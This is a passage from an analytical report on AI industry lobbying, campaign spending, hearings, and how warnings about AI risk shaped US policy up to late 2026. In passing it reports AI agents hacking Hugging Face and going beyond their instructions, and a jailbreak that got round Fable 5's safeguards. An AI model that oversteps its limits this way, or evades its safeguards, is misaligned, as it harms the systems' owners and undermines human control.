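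Higher lobbying spending does not necessarily mean more influence, because companies spend more when government threatens them and may still lose. Anthropic's lobbying grew fastest while it was in conflict with the Trump administration, and its topics in the first quarter of 2026 included its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, when the government stopped the launch of one of its models, Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

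Low spending doesn't prove that a company lacks influence either. The $2.11 million Anthropic spent is trivial for a company that spends billions on training models, and a company needs few lobbyists if senators are eager to meet its chief executive. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought elected officials adopted executives' views partly to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

The subjects in the filings are consistent with a company pursuing several goals at once. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as winning government support for the industry. OpenAI's list of subjects for the third quarter of 2026 included safety oversight, which might burden the company, and antitrust protection, which would remove a legal risk.

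### Meetings in Brussels

The European Union publishes less precise figures on lobbying money than the United States but better information about meetings. Organisations in its Transparency Register estimate their lobbying costs once a year, within a range, so researchers can't track spending by quarter as they can in the United States. Senior officials at the European Commission publish whom they met and what they discussed, whereas an American filing would show only that a company had contacted, for example, the Commerce Department.

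In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the final text of the AI Act, 77% of high-level Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees cited this figure, which comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. It is good evidence of unequal access. But the Commission had obvious reasons to talk to companies whose products it was about to regulate, and a courtesy visit counts the same as a negotiation over a clause.

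Birhane and colleagues report that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained internal papers and concluded from them that years of pressure had won technology companies exemptions for some of their main AI products. This claim is about the effect of lobbying, so it goes further than a count of meetings, but it comes from an organisation with a strong view of the matter.

### Money for and against candidates

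Developers and their investors have put much more into elections than into lobbying. Technology companies had committed more than $190 million to super PACs for the 2026 midterm elections by the spring, according to Tech Oversight. The six companies in the table spent about $18 million on lobbying in the first quarter.

The largest of these operations is Leading the Future, which had raised more than $100 million by late 2025. Its donors included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It has two affiliated super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. A linked nonprofit, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law that would preempt state laws. Meta set up two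 super PACs, one of which pledged "tens of millions" to candidates for state office who support the industry.

Leading the Future copied its methods from the cryptocurrency industry. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the network of crypto super PACs, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. The other, Zac Moffatt, co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose staff also worked on the crypto campaign. A crypto group run by one of the firm's executives had graded politicians on their support for the industry. Build American AI has sent candidates a questionnaire about AI policy, which it could use to grade them in the same way.

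Public First Action, on the other side, supports candidates who want stronger AI rules. Anthropic gave it $40 million, about seven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. The side that opposes regulation is still better funded. But since Anthropic made that donation, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was exaggerating when he said that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

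Each of the two critiques of the industry fits a different donor. Anthropic gave money to a group that wants stricter rules, as Sacks would expect. Leading the Future's backers are paying for regulatory relief. OpenAI is hard to place because the money came from Brockman, not the company, and by 2026 the company itself was asking for some stricter rules.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Think Big spent $118,350 against him in one week in late 2025, at the start of what Lau and colleagues describe as a multimillion-dollar campaign. Bores lost the primary in 2026.

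Bores's defeat in that primary doesn't show what effect the advertisements had. Voters had other reasons to prefer another candidate, and an attack by rich technology investors could have won him some sympathy as well as costing him votes. Even a long list of such results would be hard to interpret, because a super PAC chooses its own races. One that mostly opposed candidates who were already behind would have an impressive record even if its advertisements had no effect.

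Even if the money did defeat him, influencing an election would not by itself meet the two-part definition of capture, which requires a harmful policy. The primary came too late to affect the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had signed the previous December, and the industry would gain little if the winner shared his views on AI.

The campaign might have had more effect on Hochul than on voters. Transformer reported that she was considering a weaker version of the act soon after the advertisements began, and she later signed one. But trade groups had been lobbying against the original for months, so the timing is weak evidence that the advertisements influenced her.

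Fear of campaign spending may matter more than any single election result. A legislator who has seen what happened to Bores may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and nobody will know. Some evidence suggests that politicians notice such threats. When Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose others, many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI, according to one of Wei and colleagues' experts. Measuring deterrence would require comparing how many AI bills legislators sponsored before and after a campaign, both in places where the super PACs were active and in places where they weren't. The fear can't have been general in Congress, at least, because the three strongest federal bills so far appeared or took their present form after Bores had lost.

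### What policy experts worried about

Interviews can reveal influence that leaves no public trace. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans who worked on AI policy in Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the experts worked for a company that developed general-purpose models.

Most of them feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three raised the possibility that companies might use AI policy to affect competition, and two of those three doubted that it applied. An economist said that regulatory barriers to entry were beside the point "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", in effect arguing that rules add little where entry is already expensive. A think-tank executive said that developers weren't yet trying to build such barriers because they hadn't turned AI into a successful business,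 a reason that no longer holds.

A former congressional staffer gave an account closer to Sacks's charge. The staffer said large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law because this costs them little and forces competitors to meet the same standard.

Experts mentioned agenda-setting more than any other form of influence, in 15 of the 17 interviews. It includes telling policymakers which problems matter and offering a company's own voluntary policy as a model for regulation. Experts brought up direct advocacy in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in 10, but only four considered donations and gifts important at the time. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured.

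These are informed opinions from a small group whom the researchers chose partly for convenience. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before the fights over SB 1047 and SB 53, before the super PACs, and before any developer had asked for the kind of federal law that Amodei proposed in 2026, so they are better evidence about the industry in early 2024 than about Anthropic today.

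### What the news coverage contained

Birhane and colleagues' count of 249 apparent instances of capture also suggests that the industry's influence favours weak rules. The researchers found arguments that served to justify this influence in 49 of the 100 articles, and sorted them into 11 recurring types. The most common were claims that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and complaints about red tape (15). Others appealed to the national interest, competitiveness or the virtues of self-regulation, but none of the 11 types was a warning of catastrophe.

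If developers were mainly using fear to obtain rules, some sign of it would probably appear in this sample. Part of the sample came from the months around the first global AI summit in the United Kingdom, which focused on the dangers of frontier AI. The annotators also described arguments in their own words, so they could have recorded a warning of disaster.

However, they were probably not looking for one. The study's list of 27 mechanisms includes playing down the risks of AI but not exaggerating them. Researchers who think of capture mostly as weakening rules could read a developer's call for licences without marking it as capture.

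Their labels also depended heavily on judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21. They agreed in part on 44 and not at all on 35, then settled the differences by discussion. That can correct mistakes, but another team might have chosen different labels.

The choice of articles affected the results even more. The researchers took 25 from a private forum where colleagues had shared news about capture, and sampled the other 75 from Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. The frequencies therefore reflect the choice of sources as much as the industry's behavior. The researchers do not claim that any mechanism caused a regulatory outcome.

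### What senators repeated

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for influence in what politicians said at six hearings on AI oversight, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Altman asked for licences at the first. Leach coded 15 hours of testimony and identified three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies build it in line with American values.

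Senators sometimes left out witnesses' caveats. Altman said OpenAI hoped to help cure cancer and address climate change, but that its current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, spoke of curing cancer as one of AI's "enormously productive uses". He also said he didn't expect a pause in AI development, although some of the experts had called for one.

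Leach's examples don't show who influenced whom. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle. The senior Nvidia executive whom Leach quotes using the same image spoke two hearings later. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed the open letter asking for a pause. Optimism about technology was common in Washington long before these hearings, and Leach doesn't compare what the senators said with their earlier views.

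The witness list is clearer evidence of access. Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives but writes that 21 people testified, so industry's share may have been nearer to half. Either way, companies had a large part in explaining the technology to the senators who might regulate it. Leach thinks the shared assumptions made strong rules seem impossible. Yet witnesses also made some of the strictest proposals, including Altman's for a licensing agency, which an industry that only wanted to discourage regulation would hardly have suggested.

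### What companies told the agencies

Federal agencies often invite written comments before they make rules, and a company could use them to overwhelm officials with technical material that only it can supply. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether this happens in AI policy. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies, and used language models to extract and sort the sources each comment cited.

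Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude there is little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry an informational hold over regulators. They also note that these companies often call for "evidence-based" policy.

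Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies make assertions and leave the legal support to their associations.

A citation count is an imperfect measure of informational power. Regulators most need a frontier developer's knowledge of its unreleased models and internal tests, and there is usually no published source for the developer to cite. An agency with no other source may have to accept the developer's unsupported claim. The study's "business" category includes companies of every kind, so the results provide little evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic in particular. The researchers also left out comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals.

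The study measures what commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it. Other research on how agencies respond to comments is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Yackee and others that found businesses had a disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love suggests that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect rules against lawsuits.

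### Safety as an argument against oversight

Sacks thinks AI developers use safety to obtain regulation, while Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that developers use it to avoid regulation. They borrow a theory from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 that the designers of file-sharing networks had used code to reduce the burden of copyright law. Wu distinguished between avoiding an existing law and changing a future one. Yew and Judge think AI companies do both, using technologies they present as protective.

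Encryption is one of their examples of avoidance. A messaging company that can't read its users' messages protects their privacy and avoids the cost of answering government demands for those messages. In a consultation on the EU's AI Act, Google argued for prioritizing privacy-enhancing technologies and said this would make it difficult to prove compliance with the draft's dataset requirements.

Companies can try to influence future laws by pointing to the immaturity of the science of testing models. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 to concentrate on developing "nascent" methods of evaluation. In Anthropic's response to SB 1047, Amodei called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that such language makes the companies the technical authorities and directs attention towards voluntary commitments.

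The paper adds that the technologies may still protect people, and it doesn't claim to prove anyone's intentions. Its argument shows that a safety measure can also be useful against regulators, but a statement that the science is immature may be true. The company's later actions are more informative. Amodei asked for binding rules in 2026, whereas a company that only wanted to delay would have kept calling the science immature.

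A recent agreement offers a fairer test of the theory that voluntary commitments reduce support for mandatory ones. On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised the White House that they would regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. President Trump called the pact morally binding, according to Infobae. If the theory is right, Congress should have lost interest in legislation, but the bills before it had become stricter by December. None has passed, so the pact may still help to stop them.

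### Tracing influence to a result

Donations, meetings and testimony are good evidence of effort and access, but to show an effect, it helps to start with a particular change in a law and trace its causes. The best example is Anthropic's part in SB 1047. The company requested changes in a letter, and the legislature then made most of them. Anthropic had spent only $210,000 on federal lobbying the year before. However, other companies were also pressing for a weaker bill, and legislators might have amended it without Anthropic's letter.

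Heavy spending on lobbying can also fail. In 2025, Meta was the country's biggest corporate lobbyist and wanted Congress to override state AI laws, but Congress refused. President Trump later issued an order against those laws, but Meta's filings can't show whether its lobbying influenced him.

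## Whether warnings about AI risk changed government policy

Sacks's charge holds only if developers' warnings caused governments to adopt burdensome rules. Politicians have heard the warnings, and some have quoted them. But up to December 2026, the US federal government had responded mostly with voluntary arrangements, and its toughest safety measures against developers came after specific security failures.

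### Four questions about a claimed effect

A policy that follows a warning may have had nothing to do with it. Four questions help to sort the cases:

1. Did the warning come before officials started work on the policy?
2. Did officials cite the warning, or borrow ideas from it?
3. Did the policy resemble what the developers had asked for?
4. Would something else have produced the same policy anyway?

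No single piece of evidence shows whether a warning changed policy. Timing can rule out a warning as the cause but can't prove that it was, and a politician may quote a warning to justify a decision already made. It also matters whether the policy resembles what the warning's author asked for, because a warning can lead to a policy its author opposes. If a company says its product is dangerous and the government then bans the product, the warning may have influenced the government, but the company has not succeeded in shutting out rivals.

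Besides warnings, the main possible causes of policy changes are accidents, demonstrations of what a model can do, public opinion, campaigns by independent advocates, and competition with China, which has usually been an argument for lighter rules. These can be hard to separate from warnings. For example, a developer that announces its new model can break into other people's software is both giving a warning and demonstrating a capability. The source of a warning matters too, because fear spread by an academic or a disgruntled former employee isn't influence by the industry.

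### The burst of activity in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, along with hundreds of researchers.

The White House had already invited the chief executives of Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to a meeting on 4 May to promote its plan for responsible AI, according to Public Citizen's *White House Action to Rein In AI a Good First Step* (2023). ChatGPT's sudden popularity would probably have forced any government to respond in some way. Politicians also did not always take the warnings literally. At the first of the Senate hearings that Leach studied, two weeks before the statement, Richard Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine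 intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

In July, seven companies promised President Biden that they would let outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased models from theft. These commitments were voluntary and close to what the leading developers said they were already doing.

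Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. No publicly known model had yet reached that threshold. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control by deception, an idea that came from the people warning about AI risk. Most of the order dealt with other matters, such as discrimination, privacy, workers' rights and visas for skilled immigrants. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that watching the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, had added to the president's concerns.

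Biden's executive order did not create the licences Altman had asked for, but opponents still thought Biden had gone too far. The foundation of Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, sued for records that would explain why the administration had used emergency powers (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach*, 2024).

The warnings had a clearer effect in Britain. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street six days before they signed the extinction statement. In June he announced an international summit on AI safety, and he quoted the statement in a speech a few days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park in November. ChatGPT's popularity can explain why Sunak wanted a summit on AI, but not why it concentrated on catastrophic dangers from frontier models instead of, say, jobs or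 copyright. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration that such models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

But in the same speech, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The government created an institute to test frontier models, but the institute depended on developers' voluntary cooperation. The companies that had issued the warnings gained access to heads of government and had to give up little in return.

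### The reversal of 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the duty to report test results after less than 15 months. His administration then moved away from regulation. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists a January 2025 order on reducing regulatory burdens, a December 2025 order against state AI laws, and a framework for Congress in March 2026. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent.

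The warnings continued in 2025, when Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Musk, then close to the president, told Senator Ted Cruz on Cruz's podcast that the odds of AI destroying humanity were 10–20%. Cruz later said he was shaken, but a few months after the conversation he led the Senate effort to block state AI laws.

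Public opinion wasn't enough to change policy either. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. The party in power had changed since 2023, and so had the weight the government gave to beating China.

This is strong evidence against the idea that developers can frighten a government into regulating, but weaker evidence against the idea that warnings can move a government already inclined to regulate. The industry was also no longer united, since Altman had turned against government approval of models by May 2025. Amodei, who had not changed his position, thought the warnings had mostly failed. In a June 2026 essay on AI policy, he wrote that it had been hard to convince most policymakers that anything but a laissez-faire approach made sense. He thought evidence of what the models could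 do had changed the debate.

### Claude Mythos and the June order

That evidence came from his own company. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30 day government access*. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement "set off alarm bells across Silicon Valley and Washington". Officials began to consider examining frontier models before release.

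On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
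4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, in order to protect critical infrastructure.

The whole scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section as authority for any mandatory licence or approval before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the scheme to Biden's reporting duty, which was compulsory.

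Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). A source told Axios that Sacks had obtained the voluntary framework and a shorter testing window, while others pushed to make testing mandatory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, also pressed for the ban on licensing. Accounts differ on how much this lobbying changed the order. Axios describes the May version as stricter than the signed one, whereas *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls it nearly identical.

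Anthropic's announcement came before the order and probably hastened it, although neither Anthropic nor Mythos appears in the text. The flaws themselves were reason enough to act. Other developers' models were improving at the same work, so officials would soon have faced the problem even if Anthropic had kept quiet. The order also fell well short of what Anthropic wanted. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step and asked for mandatory testing about a week later. If Axios's source is right, the man who accuses Anthropic of capturing the government had the most influence on the final text.

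### The restriction on Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class model with safeguards for public use. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to switch off both models for everyone to comply.

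Officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. A trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had reported it to the government, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other companies' models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

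The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the administration had just disclaimed any power of approval in its own order. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, described the episode as the most significant federal intervention in an AI company's operations up to then.

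Anthropic's warnings about Mythos may have made officials quicker to panic over a jailbreak, but the direct cause of the restriction was another company's report of a flaw. The government was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, but revenge became a less likely motive when the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 as well.

Anthropic had supported giving the government power to block dangerous models, so in one sense it got what it had asked for. But it wanted a law with a fair and transparent process, and instead it received a private letter with no details of the concern. Its customers could not use its best product for nearly three weeks. OpenAI, which might have profited, had to restrict its own launch and said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". Critics thought the main winners were Chinese developers of open models,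 who gained time to catch up. Kahn noted that the British government had begun to study what losing access to American models would cost the country. Anthropic agreed to work with officials on standards for future models. Those standards could eventually suit it, but the shutdown would have been a very expensive way to obtain them.

### Hugging Face and the Coxon resignation

An accident then prompted legislative proposals that three years of warnings had not. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way of shutting them down. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the hack when they announced a bill on controlling AI agents, according to WLRN.

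The hack can't explain everything that followed it. The FRONTIER Act also came before the House in July, but its sponsors had published a draft in June. Earlier warnings may also have led Congress to see the hack as an early case of AI escaping human control, when it might otherwise have treated it as an ordinary failure of computer security.

On 8 September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. His posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10%.

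Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). The response was broader than after earlier warnings by AI company staff and included politicians who seldom spoke about AI (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026). Cruz said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning" (International Business Times, *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, 2026). It reminded him of what Musk had told him the year before.

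Most of the bills these politicians promoted already existed or were in preparation. Lieu called the resignation "exhibit number 739" for passing his kill-switch bill. Cruz was working on legislation with Senator Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, who had said in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their plan to ban superintelligence. Both then used his words to promote it, as Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* shows. The idea of a special House committee on AI did gain support after the resignation, and Solender's sources gave it a decent chance of happening.

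The warnings did not persuade Republican leaders. The House had four working days left before the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a bill about data centres, which had become unpopular with voters for reasons unrelated to the warnings. A senior Democrat also said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

Coxon's case also does not fit Sacks's argument well. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares to speak and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks and had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, according to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*. If his posts influenced Congress, that influence came from a critic of the industry, although his claims carried weight partly because he had worked in it.

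### The September pledge and the Sanders bill

Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days after Coxon's resignation, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with it. Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". On 29 September he met the industry's leaders at the White House, where six companies signed a pledge to regulate themselves. The accord calls for outside audits and board oversight. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it also calls for each company to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, and have an internal team check that these controls work.

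The words about unintended hacking obviously come from that summer's incidents, which by then involved Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. The White House also had to consider voters. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and the executives promised the same day to do more for communities that objected to data centres.

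Amodei had wanted government power behind such commitments. After the meeting he said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The accord is closer to the views of Jensen Huang, who had called talk of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense" and signed it readily. The signatories received a presidential endorsement for measures that some of them had already taken or promised, plus regular meetings at which they would set safety standards themselves. However, according to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

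The Sanders bill, which its sponsors unveiled six days earlier, shows what a politician who takes the warnings at face value might propose. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most powerful systems until a new federal department wrote safety rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter, and the government would have to approve each advanced model. Executives who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and their companies could have to hand over their technology for destruction, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

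Casar defended the bill by saying that billionaires "admit" their technology puts countless lives at risk. Of all the federal proposals, this one draws most on the developers' own statements, and they also have the most reason to fear it. A system of charters could still protect its first recipients, but a company planning to entrench itself would be unlikely to want to start with a ban on the product it hopes to build.

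### Warnings as evidence in court

Opponents have been using AI leaders' own words against them since 2023, when a Hawaii resident sued OpenAI. He asked a federal court to bar its products from the state until the company could show it had the safety measures it had called for, as he explained in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits brought a bigger case in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They asked the court to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. Their complaint quotes Amodei and Musk on the possible destruction of civilisation. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), it also cites a securities filing made two days before the suit, in which Anthropic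 told investors that the harm from an AI catastrophe might be too great for the entire insurance industry to cover.

The lawsuit relies on a California law against unfair business practices. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, and they cite actual hacking incidents as well as future dangers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The companies' statements help show that they knew about the risk, but not that the law allows a judge to halt an industry.

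In another case, four subscribers to AI services claim that the leaders' public agreement on a slowdown was an illegal deal between competitors that would give customers less for their money. The subscribers do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Developers can therefore be sued both for failing to stop and for agreeing to slow down.

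The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, relies less on executives' predictions. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, connects the inquiry to cases in which AI systems went beyond their instructions. In October the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It has not accused either company of breaking the law.

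The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doesn't accept the developers' account of the incidents. He said the logs showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Ferguson also helps lead a presidential task force that ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. He has therefore imposed a burden on the companies because of what their products did, even though he rejects the idea of rogue AI. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models.

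### Does talk of extinction change public opinion?

Warnings might influence policy indirectly, by frightening voters who then press politicians to act. Critics have long worried that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), showing news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Different groups read about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

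These results count against crowding out among ordinary readers. But reading a few headlines in an experiment is very different from following years of news coverage, and Hoes and Gilardi measured people's concern, not whether they voted differently or contacted a politician. Governments can also act on fewer issues than voters can worry about. When the Bletchley summit concentrated on frontier risks, more than 100 civil society organisations complained that it had sidelined the people AI was already affecting. But Biden's executive order that same week covered both kinds of harm, so a government can address catastrophic risks without neglecting other harms.

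CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an AP-NORC poll on public concern about AI. By the autumn of 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Polls like this can't show how much of the worry comes from the warnings. The investor Gavin Baker blames Amodei for turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres. Amodei says the main problem is a lack of trust in the industry. If Baker is right, the warnings have damaged Anthropic's business, which needs data centres more than most businesses do.

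### Attention, voluntary measures and law

The case that the warnings had an effect is strongest for political attention. Sunak quoted the extinction statement, Cruz and Sanders quoted Coxon, and the Bletchley agenda is hard to explain without the warnings. Developers share this influence with academics, nonprofits and their own dissenting employees, and they can't control how politicians use the warnings.

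Warnings about AI risk probably also contributed to the voluntary measures of 2023 and 2026, but officials had another reason to act each time, and the companies had already adopted much of what they promised. The measures gave developers prestige and some influence over standards, but no power to keep competitors out of the market. In 2026, the option of a voluntary deal may also have helped the White House resist compulsory measures.

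Sacks's premise fails for now on binding federal law, because Congress has passed no law regulating frontier models. Biden's reporting duty was the closest thing to a burdensome rule that followed the warnings of 2023, and it ended with the change of president. The government used powers it already had to impose the compulsory measures of 2026 on the companies that had been giving the warnings. State laws support Sacks's premise better, since Anthropic campaigned for SB 53, but independent groups sponsored that bill and most of the industry opposed it.

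## What AI safety rules cost and which firms bear the cost

AI safety rules favour incumbents if they cost rivals a larger share of revenue or delay them for longer. Nobody has yet measured either effect, because California's SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. But the legal texts show who has to comply, and together with rough estimates of the cost, they suggest that the existing rules burden mid-sized developers behind the leaders most, though probably not enough to drive them out of the market.

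### Who has to comply

SB 53 sorts developers by computing power and then by revenue. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained one is a "large frontier developer" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from other businesses and from affiliates counts, so a startup controlled by Google would meet the revenue test from its first day.

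Large developers must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played
- send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger
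- give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

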